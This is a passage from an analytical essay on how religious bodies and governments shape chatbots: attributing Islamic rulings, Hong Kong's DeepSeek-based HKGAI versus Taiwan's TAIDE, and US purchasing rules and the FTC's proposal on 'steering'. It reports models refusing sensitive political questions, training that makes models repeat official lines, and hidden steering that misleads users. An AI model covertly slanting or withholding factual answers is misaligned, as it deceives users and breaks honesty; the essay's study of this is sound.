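The statement "In Hanafi law, the grandfather takes everything" describes a body of texts, so an atheist and a Hanafi judge could look it up in the same books and agree that it is true. Whether the grandfather should take everything is a separate question, which the books can settle only for someone who accepts their authority. A chatbot therefore seems able to avoid the conflict between doctrine and truth by attributing doctrinal claims to their source.

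The argument is sound within limits, but the attribution has to be precise. Saying "Islam gives the grandfather everything" attributes one school's teaching to the whole religion. The date of a teaching can matter as much as the school. The Catholic Church's official catechism allowed the death penalty in very rare cases until 2018, when Pope Francis had it changed to call the penalty "inadmissible". A Catholic assistant that retrieved the older text would quote a genuine Church document but misreport the Church's current teaching.

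A chatbot that quotes a hadith needs to name the collection that reports it and say how scholars grade its reliability. Users can check those details, whereas "the Prophet said this" is a historical claim that scholars may dispute. Ansari's hadith tool supplies both the collection and the grade, but if the model omits them from its answer, it presents a doubtful report as fact.

A chatbot can also use attribution to avoid a factual question. Some Christians believe, based on Genesis, that the Earth is several thousand years old, and geologists can show that this is false without settling any question of faith. If a pupil asks a national chatbot how old the Earth is and it says only what believers think, the answer is slanted.

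People often want guidance rather than a description of a tradition. When Kadous and colleagues sorted 10,000 conversations with Ansari by purpose, questions about how to practise Islam were about as common as questions about understanding it. Someone who asks whether an anaesthetic breaks the fast wants to know whether to eat. "You need to make up the day" is the natural reply, and repeating "according to the Shafi'i school" in every sentence would be tiresome.

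Whether the short form is honest depends on where the user reads it. People who open Ansari have chosen an assistant that describes itself as Sunni, so the context supplies the attribution, as it does when someone asks Claude what a tarot card means. But the context doesn't identify the Sunni school, so a disputed ruling still needs a label. Humain Chat answers questions on all subjects, and a user who asks it about a mortgage may have no religious question in mind, so the short form would present doctrine as general advice.

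### The objection from clerical authority

Even a perfectly attributed answer might do harm if people stop asking scholars. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, argues that authority in Islam traditionally rests on chains of transmission, trained legal reasoning and scholarly consensus. A scholar who issues a fatwa, or religious ruling, is answerable for it to the community and to God. With a chatbot, developers, institutions and the people who selected the texts share responsibility, and a user who receives a bad ruling may have nobody to appeal to.

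Ahmad also worries that chatbots tend to give a single fluent answer, whereas Islamic law treats disagreement as a normal result of careful interpretation. An invented ruling, a weak hadith and a well-established but disputed position can sound equally certain.

New media have prompted similar fears before. Ahmad recounts that the Ottoman authorities resisted the printing press until the eighteenth century, partly for fear of errors in copies of the Qur'an. Cassette sermons spread in the 1970s and 1980s, and fatwa websites in the 1990s. Each widened access to religious teaching without replacing religious scholars. But the comparison has limits, as Ahmad points out. A book or cassette gives everyone the same teaching, while a chatbot applies Islamic law to one person's circumstances, which used to be the scholar's job.

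A better reply is that chatbots give access to people who may have had no one to ask, such as those who live far from a mosque or speak a language few scholars know. Kadous and colleagues also found that imams and teachers were among Ansari's heaviest users, mostly for drafting sermons and lessons. This supports the idea that chatbots can assist scholars rather than replace them, although a mistake repeated in a sermon reaches more people and carries the imam's authority.

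Developers also try to limit what their tools claim to be. Fanar-Sadiq does not issue binding fatwas, and Ansari is prompted to give helpline numbers to people in a mental-health crisis and then encourage them to contact an imam or their community. Kadous and colleagues concede that such measures cannot stop people from treating a fluent machine as an authority. Some religious institutions keep tighter control. Dubai's religious affairs department launched a chatbot that answers only a fixed set of common questions, and robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca can connect pilgrims to a human scholar by video.

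The inheritance question shows where a scholar or judge is still needed. A chatbot can tell the grandfather and the brother that the schools disagree, but the family can divide the estate only one way, so somebody with recognised authority has to decide which rule applies. A chatbot that made this clear would direct people to that authority.

The objection is stronger when a chatbot does decide, because whoever controls its instructions then gains some of the scholar's authority. New instructions can quickly change a chatbot's advice. On JaleesBench, a test of whether religious assistants hold to sound advice under pressure, from a team that Kadous also leads, a one-page instruction raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84. A different page could as easily have moved its advice towards one school or one government's preferred clergy. Ahmad asks whether state-backed models will concentrate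 the power to interpret Islam. A scholar who suspected such a change in Ansari could look for it in the published prompt.

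## Hong Kong and Taiwan: two local models with opposite aims

Hong Kong and Taiwan have each funded a language model, partly because models made elsewhere handle their speech, institutions and slang badly. But their political aims are opposed. The developers of Hong Kong's model, HKGAI, test whether its answers comply with the law of the People's Republic of China. Taiwan's model, TAIDE, is meant to counter Chinese bias in global AI systems, according to Taiwan News' *Taiwan develops AI model to protect language and culture*.

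Hong Kong builds its model on DeepSeek, and Taiwan has built its own on open-weight models from Meta and Google, so neither government's model would count as sovereign under Russian law.

### How Hong Kong retrained DeepSeek

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology leads HKGAI, a publicly funded centre that develops a model of the same name. In April 2025 the Hong Kong government's *LCQ7*, a written reply to a legislator, put the centre's research and running costs at about HK$235 million (roughly US$30 million).

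The centre released its first DeepSeek-based model in February 2025. *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 685 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning all the parameters of a DeepSeek model, but doesn't specify which one. According to Xinhua, the release of DeepSeek-R1 early that year made the model possible, and the adaptation took little more than a month.

The team collected questions and answers about Hong Kong values, mathematics, code and science, and had local annotators correct the answers. For example, if the original reply to "What happened in Hong Kong in 2019?" was a refusal, an annotator might replace it with a paragraph about that year's protests. The team trained a second model, HKValue-Aligner, on many such corrections so that it could turn an original answer into a corrected one. They then ran it on other answers, which produced more corrections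 than people could have written.

These pairs trained a reward model, the kind that predicts which answers people prefer. If the corrected answer has the score r₁ and the original r₂, the probability that a person prefers the correction is

e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

With scores of 2 and 0, that comes to about 88%. The main model then trained on these scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

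The method repeats the annotators' choices on a larger scale. If they had called the events of 2019 "riots" in a few dozen corrections, HKValue-Aligner could have learned to write "riots" in thousands of others. The annotators' instructions therefore matter a great deal, but Han and colleagues did not publish them or give the number of corrections.

They also show no training example that applies "one country, two systems", the arrangement under which Hong Kong keeps its own legal and economic system within China. They cite this arrangement as a reason the city needs its own model, but it is unclear how it shaped the corrections. They concede that their annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in the city.

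A retrieval system supplies current information from the centre's own databases, Google and Bing, and a moderation stage then checks the answer. The public can use the chatbot through the HKChat app, which opened in November 2025. The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025) reports that users complained most often about slow replies, which were partly due to the large amount of computing power the repeated searches need.

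### What counts as a safe answer

The political standard is easiest to see in the Adversarial HK Value Benchmark, which the team built from 300 sensitive questions. Human assessors marked an answer "safe" if it was ethical, neutral and compliant with mainland and Hong Kong law. They marked it "unsafe" if it was controversial, risky or harmful. Each cell below gives the percentages of safe answers, stock refusals and unsafe answers, in that order:

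| Questions | HKGAI-V1 | Kimi | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Hong Kong issues | 79 / 4 / 17 | 53 / 42 / 5 | 10.7 / 0.6 / 88.7 |
| Attempts to trick the model | 68 / 15.5 / 16.5 | 65 / 29 / 6 | 63 / 29 / 8 |
| Ordinary safety | 82 / 18 / 0 | 83 / 17 / 0 | 91 / 8 / 1 |

ChatGPT gave the largest share of safe answers to ordinary safety questions and by far the smallest to questions about Hong Kong. The drop probably comes from the scoring rather than from less careful answers, because any answer judged controversial counts as unsafe, and an accurate account of a political dispute can easily be controversial. Its answers may also have favored one side, but Han and colleagues publish none of them, so readers can't check.

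The benchmark's reference to mainland law is a choice, since the mainland's core-values rule does not cover a chatbot offered only in Hong Kong. Few national laws apply there, the best known being the 2020 national security law, but the benchmark's wording is not limited to them.

In a second test of 100 questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused 56%, HKGAI-V1 refused 13%, and HKGAI-V1 with retrieval refused none. Some of DeepSeek's refusals may have come from a filter in its own service, since the team recorded warnings or error messages during the test. If so, Hong Kong avoided those refusals by running the model itself.

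Han and colleagues also counted stock ideological replies, which they call "red-leaning" templates. These made up 13% of HKGAI-V1's answers without retrieval and none with it. The team evidently regarded them as a defect, which counts against the view that the centre only wanted a Cantonese mouthpiece for Beijing. But the team classed all 100 answers with retrieval as "positive/neutral", a category it defines as accurate, culturally sensitive and unbiased. A slanted answer that praised the government could also be put in that category. The drop from 56 refusals to none helps users only if the new answers are candid.

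The centre's claim to have embedded local values also rests on *Beaver-zh-hk*, a safety test of 2,508 items on which HKGAI-V1 gave harmless answers 88.95% of the time, compared with 70.41% for DeepSeek-R1. The fuller results in PKU-Alignment's *Beaver-zh-hk* (2025) weaken that claim. On the items about Hong Kong's politics, law and society, which make up about 40% of the test, HKGAI-V1 led R1 by only 5.2 points. Those items account for about 2 of the 18.5 points between the models, and items on general hazards account for the rest. DeepSeek-V3, which had no Hong Kong training, scored highest of all ten models on the Hong Kong items, with 96.0% compared with 91.1% for HKGAI-V1.

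A high score on such a test may be a poor measure of how informative a model is. SenseTime's Cantonese model came second on the Hong Kong items, with 92.7%. Yet when reporters tried the company's chatbot for Hong Kong in July 2024, it could not explain the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 or the protests of 2019, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool*. The two versions may have differed, but the test would not count silence on these subjects as harmful.

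The centre has replaced the model that received all these scores with HKGAI-V3, released in June 2026. Shen's *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips* reports that V3 is built on DeepSeek V4 and can run on Chinese chips. Han and colleagues had written that the original training predetermined V1's "inherent biases", so a new base model brings new biases to look for. They had also planned an independent oversight board and a written constitution for the model, based partly on the Basic Law, Hong Kong's founding legal document. Xinhua's October 2026 account of V3 does not mention the board or the constitution.

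### Taiwan: choosing texts instead of marking answers

The Taiwanese project is less well documented. Its official pages describe base models, data and office tasks in some detail, but give much less information about how the model should handle politics.

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council launched TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in April 2023. Its *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists versions based on Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, followed in August 2025 by one based on Google's Gemma 3. The latest version listed, from February 2026, has 12 billion parameters and was given additional training on Taiwanese text to improve its knowledge of local culture, geography and history. According to Chuang, in *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development*, the council once had doubts about continuing the project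 but has since dropped them.

Starting from Llama or Gemma largely avoids Beijing's positions, because a team does not have to remove the refusals that DeepSeek's developers trained into their models. But American models have their own gaps, and some also refuse to criticise Xi Jinping.

The rest depends on the training text. "Trustworthy" refers at least partly to copyright, since National Taiwan University's *TAIDE* emphasises that the developers used only licensed data. In December 2025 the government opened a public collection for anyone training a model, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* presents as a source of traditional Chinese text suited to Taiwan's language, culture and daily life. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that by 2026 it held more than 3,000 datasets and 1.2 billion tokens, the word fragments that models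 process. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in a modern pretraining set.

The first suppliers are more than 200 government agencies, including the education and culture ministries and the councils for indigenous and Hakka affairs. The Ministry of Digital Affairs wants coherent, complete and fluent text that reflects Taiwan's cultural characteristics. Focus Taiwan's *'Sovereign AI language database' due before year-end* (2025) reports that ministries reviewed their own datasets, using draft licensing terms to help decide what was suitable.

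These criteria concern style, origin and copyright. An inaccurate ministry report could meet all of them, while a well-researched book criticising the ministry would have to come in another way, such as through a licence from its publisher. Taiwan's approach is closer to selecting pretraining text than to writing answers. It makes the official view easier for a model to learn but doesn't require the model to repeat it.

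### Three questions for both models

The two projects can be compared by how each would treat the question "Is Taiwan part of China?" In a careful answer, a chatbot would state that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, that Taiwan elects its own government, and that most countries do not formally recognise it as a state. The chatbot would also attribute the competing sovereignty claims to Beijing and Taipei.

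An assessor using Hong Kong's criteria might approve this answer as neutral. But mainland law holds that Taiwan is part of China, so another assessor could mark it as non-compliant, or simply controversial. "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" would be the safer reply. When Hong Kong Free Press tested DeepSeek in January 2025, the chatbot's answers on Taiwan's status and the 2019 protests echoed the Party line, according to Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), which republished the test.

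The published criteria for Taiwan's training text don't determine what a model will say about Taiwan's status. A model trained on a lot of Taiwanese government text would probably call Taiwan a sovereign state, formally the Republic of China. If it left out how few governments recognise that state, its answer would be slanted too, in the opposite direction. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the digital minister has described the collection as reflecting Taiwan's cultural characteristics "and perspectives". Taiwan's parties disagree about relations with China, so one could reasonably ask whose perspectives the collection reflects.

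The answer to "What were the 2019 protests in Hong Kong about?" is easier to check. They began over an unpopular bill and grew into an anti-government movement. In a white paper, the Chinese government instead blames "anti-China agitators" and hostile outside forces for undermining the city's development. A chatbot that gave only this accusation, even if it named the source, would not tell the reader what the protesters wanted. The fuller answer is risky under Hong Kong's criteria, but nothing in Taiwan's discourages it.

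The third question comes from Xinhua's report, in which an old man asks HKChat how to apply for a living allowance and gets a list of required documents. A government supporter and a jailed activist could both check the list against the same form.

### Can a developer add the language without the politics?

The allowance question requires cultural fit, meaning that a model's answers reflect how people in a place speak and which local facts apply. Political alignment is about which side the answers favor when those people disagree. Most of the benefits that both governments advertise come from cultural fit.

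*Taiwan LLM* (2023), which describes a separate project, gives examples of local terms that ChatGPT misread. Asked about "NTU", ChatGPT gave the address of a university in Singapore, while the Taiwanese model recognised it as National Taiwan University. ChatGPT also took "22K" to mean the purity of gold, but in Taiwan it is shorthand for graduates' low starting pay, about NT$22,000 a month. A model can learn both meanings without taking any position on the island's status.

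Developers can also test the two separately. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and translation between Mandarin and Cantonese to measure knowledge of Hong Kong and its languages. HKGAI-V1 scored 81.4% on this test, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 76.6% and GPT-4o at 70.5%. This result is better evidence than any of the safety scores that the local training worked, and it doesn't depend on what an assessor finds controversial.

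Separating them in training is harder. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) first continued the pretraining of an existing model on Cantonese and Hong Kong text. It then added the ability to follow instructions without further training, by a sum of parameters:

new model = Cantonese-trained base + (chat model − original base).

The part in brackets is everything that fine-tuning changed in the chat model. If the maker trained the model to avoid politics at that stage, adding those changes could transfer the avoidance along with the useful skills, even if the Cantonese text was apolitical.

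Some political content seems to have an identifiable place inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports an experiment in steering, or strengthening a chosen internal signal while a model writes. The steered model introduced itself as Alibaba's and declared loyalty to the country, to "patriots administering Hong Kong" and to "one country, two systems". Researchers may also be able to weaken such a signal, but whether that would leave the model's knowledge of Hong Kong intact is a separate question.

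Even then, some phrases belong to both categories. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of legal knowledge, uses "one country, two systems" to explain that Hong Kong has common law and its own Court of Final Appeal. A chatbot without this information would give bad legal advice. The Chinese government uses the same phrase to justify its security policy. Developers can keep the legal facts and attribute the justification to the government, but only if annotators are free to mark the difference.

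### Whom the sponsor answers to

That freedom is doubtful in Hong Kong. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the authorities arrested a student and a YouTuber for "sedition" after they spoke out. An annotator who marked frank criticism of Beijing as safe would have reason to worry about the consequences. Hong Kong residents who dislike the standard also cannot vote out the government that pays for it. Taiwanese voters can remove theirs, and TVBS News reports that legislators there have questioned the deputy digital minister about the training text.

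Democratic control can't make an answer true, but it does change the chance that someone will expose a false one and get it corrected. A majority may be content with a flattering account of its own history, which leaves minorities dependent on courts, the press and access to other chatbots.

Hong Kong has good practical reasons to build a local model, since OpenAI restricts access to its services there and Cantonese speakers need a model that understands them. Those reasons justify the language training and the help with government forms, but not a rule that treats controversy as a safety defect. Taiwan's project deserves a more favourable verdict, mainly because its published rules select texts without prescribing answers, and partly because voters can object. The project has also put its model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so anyone who suspects a political slant can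 download it and ask about Taiwan's status.

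## The United States: purchasing rules and the FTC's accuracy proposal

Private companies build chatbots in the United States, and the Constitution makes it hard for officials to dictate what those chatbots say. The federal government has instead used its power as a customer and its authority over advertising. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits which language models federal agencies may buy. In July 2026, the FTC proposed treating some kinds of hidden slant as deceiving the public.

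### The two principles

Order 14319 allows agencies to buy only models developed in line with two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This procedural standard resembles the one in Anthropic's constitution.

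The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency could therefore buy a chatbot that argues one side of a debate on request.

The order defines diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in AI as distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". It gives three examples of the harm: one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures; another refused to produce images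 celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races; and a third generated text saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

### Is the order neutral?

Suppose a later president replaced the five concepts named in the order with five that are popular on the right, such as American exceptionalism and traditional gender roles, and changed nothing else. Most supporters of the present order would probably call the new one biased, even though its two principles were the same.

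The words "such as" make DEI only an example, so a model trained to praise the Republican Party would also break the neutrality principle. But a developer with limited time will test first for the faults that the customer has named. If it isn't sure which way an answer leans, it has more reason to worry that the answer leans left than that it leans right.

The five concepts also differ in kind. Critical race theory is a school of legal scholarship that a chatbot can describe without endorsing. Unconscious bias is a hypothesis that psychologists test. "Systemic racism" combines empirical claims about how institutions treat people with a judgement about what to call the result.

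The two principles can therefore conflict. Suppose researchers send lenders identical applications under different names, and the lenders reject one ethnic group more often. A truthful answer about lending would mention the experiment, but a developer might worry that mentioning it "incorporates" unconscious bias. As with China's Article 4, the safest course would be to omit the finding.

The list of concepts wasn't needed to address the order's own examples. A picture that gets a Viking's race wrong is historically inaccurate whatever the developer's motive, and a rule requiring similar treatment of similar requests would cover the one-sided refusals. Both examples concern pictures, but the order binds agencies only when they buy models that write text. The list matters mainly when an answer uses one of the named concepts without getting a fact wrong, and in those cases it favours one side.

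### What vendors have to hand over

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, turned the principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and lists none of the five concepts. The order remains the source of the rule, but an official working only from the memo would have no list of disfavoured ideas.

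The memo covers any language model an agency buys, for any use. It exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. Agencies don't have to apply the contract rules to models under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles.

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

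- a policy on acceptable uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for the system prompt, the types of answers that filters block, and the results of bias tests. Such a test might compare a model's answers to matching requests about a Democrat and a Republican. OpenAI and Anthropic publish measurements of their models' political balance.

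The agency can also ask what training took place outside the United States, and what changes the developer made to comply with any government other than the US federal government. The second question would cover changes made for Colorado as well as those made for the Chinese regulator. But a reseller whose product runs on an open-weight Chinese model may not know how the original developer trained it to handle Chinese politics, and the memo acknowledges that information becomes scarcer the further a vendor is from the developer.

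M-26-04 contains no question bank or pass mark. China's standard requires at least 2,000 general test questions, whereas a US agency can approve a model by reading documents and then wait for its staff to report bad answers. This gives vendors more freedom and makes the result depend heavily on what each official considers ideological.

The penalties are contractual. Vought tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If the vendor hasn't fixed the problem after a reasonable period, the order also makes it pay for removing its model.

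New tenders had to include such terms from the day of the memo. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before extending them. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, was to supply sample transparency clauses through a shared repository. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

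The administration took its most prominent action against an AI vendor outside this process. In late February 2026, two weeks before the March deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was over the company's terms of use for the military, but Trump also called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the company's perceived politics were part of the reason for the order. If they are right, a vendor can't protect itself just by submitting good bias tests.

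The three groups nevertheless concede that the order may well be lawful as a rule for the government's own purchases, because a government can generally choose which speech it adopts. For example, a city library that declines to buy an encyclopedia isn't censoring the publisher.

The effect may still reach people who never use a federal chatbot. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that companies can't make fifty versions of one model, so a strict rule in a large state can become a national standard. The same reasoning applies to a large federal customer. A developer could limit its changes to a system prompt for agencies, but if it retrains the model to satisfy them, every other customer gets the retrained model too.

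### The FTC's argument, step by step

Order 14319 advised caution about regulating the workings of AI models sold on the private market. Less than a year later, on 1 July 2026, the FTC issued a proposal that applies to that market. The proposal rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choices.

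Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems. In doing so they represent, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. People trust the results. The proposal cites one developer's finding that consumers accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
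3. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy, unless the company has told them otherwise.
4. A company "steers" a system when it deliberately designs it to pursue some objective other than the one users asked for or would expect. The FTC's example is a model secretly trained to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions.
5. Steering of this kind is likely to deceive users. The company's motive makes no difference, whether it acted from conviction, under public pressure or to obey a state law.

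According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology would not break the law, although a company could break it by misrepresenting how often they occur. In the Velmar example, a chatbot might give the dam's death toll as 240 because it hallucinated the number or because its developer had trained it to repeat the official figure. Only the second would be steering, even though the user gets the same false answer in both cases.

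Disclosure can cure the problem because deception is a mismatch between what users expect and what they get. A company can fix the mismatch by changing the model or by telling users what to expect. The developer in Velmar could keep the answer "240" if a notice beside the chat box explained that the service gives official government figures.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal would require the notice to plainly dispel the idea that the system aims for the most accurate answer, and to be more prominent and persistent the more the system conflicts with what users expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be sufficient in practice.

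Both members of the commission voted to publish the proposal, and the public had until 31 July to comment. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposed statement, and no final version had appeared by mid-October 2026.

Even a final version would not directly bind anyone. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* says policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court. The digital-rights groups cite a 2010 ruling in which a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Communications Commission's order enforcing its 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast. The court did so because policy statements don't give an agency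 powers that Congress has not granted.

### How good is the evidence of deception?

Bilal Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees with the FTC that AI companies must obey section 5, that motive is irrelevant, and that fine print can't correct a prominent false impression. But he thinks the FTC is wrong to infer a single promise from the whole industry's advertising.

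The advertising includes the slogans "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed calls these puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that customers don't take literally. The FTC's earlier AI cases were based on claims that could be checked, for example that a product could replace a lawyer or detect weapons. The agency would normally need evidence, such as a consumer survey, that people read a precise promise into a slogan, but it cites none.

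The 90% figure may show that people rely on chatbots, but they could do so while assuming that a chatbot also weighs safety, legality and tone. The FTC acknowledges that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It also admits that it may be difficult to determine where bias begins.

Sayyed found equally weak support for the claim that companies train models to distort facts. The proposal relies on one Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Weak evidence doesn't rule out the practice, and Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand documents from companies to find out before settling its policy.

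### Colorado's law as the FTC reads it

The FTC's proposal includes a section on state law because Trump asked for it. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, gave the agency 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The agency took more than twice that long to do so.

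Its example is Colorado's AI Act, which the FTC interprets as pressing companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for one group than another even where nobody intended them. A company that altered its answers to comply would be steering. Federal law would override a state law that required such deception, because the state law would conflict with section 5. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress has not said in the FTC Act that it displaces state law.

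Colorado had already replaced the act that first drew the administration's attention. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that the contested rules were no longer law. The FTC describes a broad duty and refers to the "recently revised" act, but IAPP's *A View from DC* attributes that duty to the repealed version.

The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As the digital-rights groups describe it, it covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in fields such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It excludes systems not intended for such decisions. Developers must document their systems, and the businesses that use them must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the act helps determine how much of the fault lies with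 the developer.

None of these duties requires a false answer. Sayyed points out a further weakness in the preemption argument. If a notice to users cures the deception, a company can obey both laws by changing its system to satisfy Colorado and disclosing the change to satisfy the FTC. State and federal law conflict when nobody can comply with both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. Having to publish a notice is a burden, but Sayyed doesn't accept that this burden obstructs what Congress wanted.

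The only precedent the FTC cites is *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court overrode a Michigan rule on natural gas pipeline companies' finances because Congress had given a federal regulator comprehensive control of the interstate gas trade. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and doesn't give the FTC comparable control over AI design.

### The First Amendment objections

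The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech. Courts have only partly settled whether it protects a chatbot's answers. The digital-rights groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as expression, and wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers skewed. The groups argue that an AI developer makes similar choices when it selects training text, rates answers and writes a system prompt.

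*Moody* was not about chatbots, however. Sayyed notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, left open whether choices delegated to a language model are a human being's expression. The argument is probably strongest for a system prompt, which a person writes, and weaker for tendencies that emerged in training without anyone choosing them.

If the First Amendment does apply, earlier Supreme Court rulings count heavily against a federal accuracy standard. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which concerned compulsory flag salutes in schools, the Court held that officials may not prescribe what is orthodox in politics or religion. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it rejected a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, even though the state argued that a few owners controlled the press. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down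 a ban on lying about military medals, partly because a general power to punish falsehood would have no clear limit.

The groups ask readers to imagine the same proposal applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent warning. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, makes the same comparison with encyclopedias and cable news. According to the Cato Institute's *Public Comment*, the FTC already sent Apple News a warning on much the same grounds in February 2026, suggesting that the way the service chose stories could deceive its users.

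R Street objects for the same reason, calling the FTC's approach "algorithmic speech policing". It does share the administration's worry about conflicting state laws. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills across the country and wants Congress to set a national framework.

Disclosure, the FTC's remedy, raises its own constitutional problem. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", and *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) confirmed that limit. "This model's system prompt contains the following instructions" would probably qualify, but "This model puts ideology ahead of accuracy" would require the company to accuse itself. The three groups therefore suggest requiring companies to publish existing system prompts or standard model cards. They cite *Who Controls the Conversation?*, in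 which 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts.

A nonbinding policy can still restrict speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state commission had unlawfully restrained speech through informal threats. An FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. A developer might therefore soften its model's answers on race or history without ever receiving a complaint, and nobody outside the company would know.

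### Hidden steering or disfavoured opinions

Supporters of the proposal can answer that the FTC would be punishing companies for hiding a chatbot's political slant, not for the slant itself. A company could make its chatbot as left-wing or right-wing as it liked, as long as it told users. The First Amendment gives little protection to fraud, as the Supreme Court restated in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a talk-therapy case that Sayyed cites. Even the digital-rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what it advertises.

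How widely this defence applies depends on what the FTC would have to prove. Suppose a company in Velmar advertises that its chatbot follows no government instructions, but uses the system prompt to make it give the death toll as 240. A regulator could win by comparing the advertisement with the prompt. It would not need to check the burial registers, because the case would be just as strong if 240 were correct.

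If the company had promised only "an expert in your pocket", the regulator would have to show that an expert would have answered differently, and so would have to decide how many people died. It could examine records to check a death toll, but if the question were whether the government owes the victims' families an apology, there would be no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's.

Sayyed would limit the FTC to asking whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. The agency could not judge whether the system's advice or opinions were the best available. This narrower version could survive most of the constitutional objections, but it would cover far less than the FTC proposes because few companies make testable promises about their chatbots' politics.

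The defence also assumes that the agency would pursue hidden steering in every political direction. The agency's examples concern "equity", historical injustices, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". It exempts refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and limits imposed for cybersecurity, without showing that users expect these any more than the steering it objects to. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the FTC had taken no action against xAI, despite evidence that the company had altered its chatbot Grok's answers.

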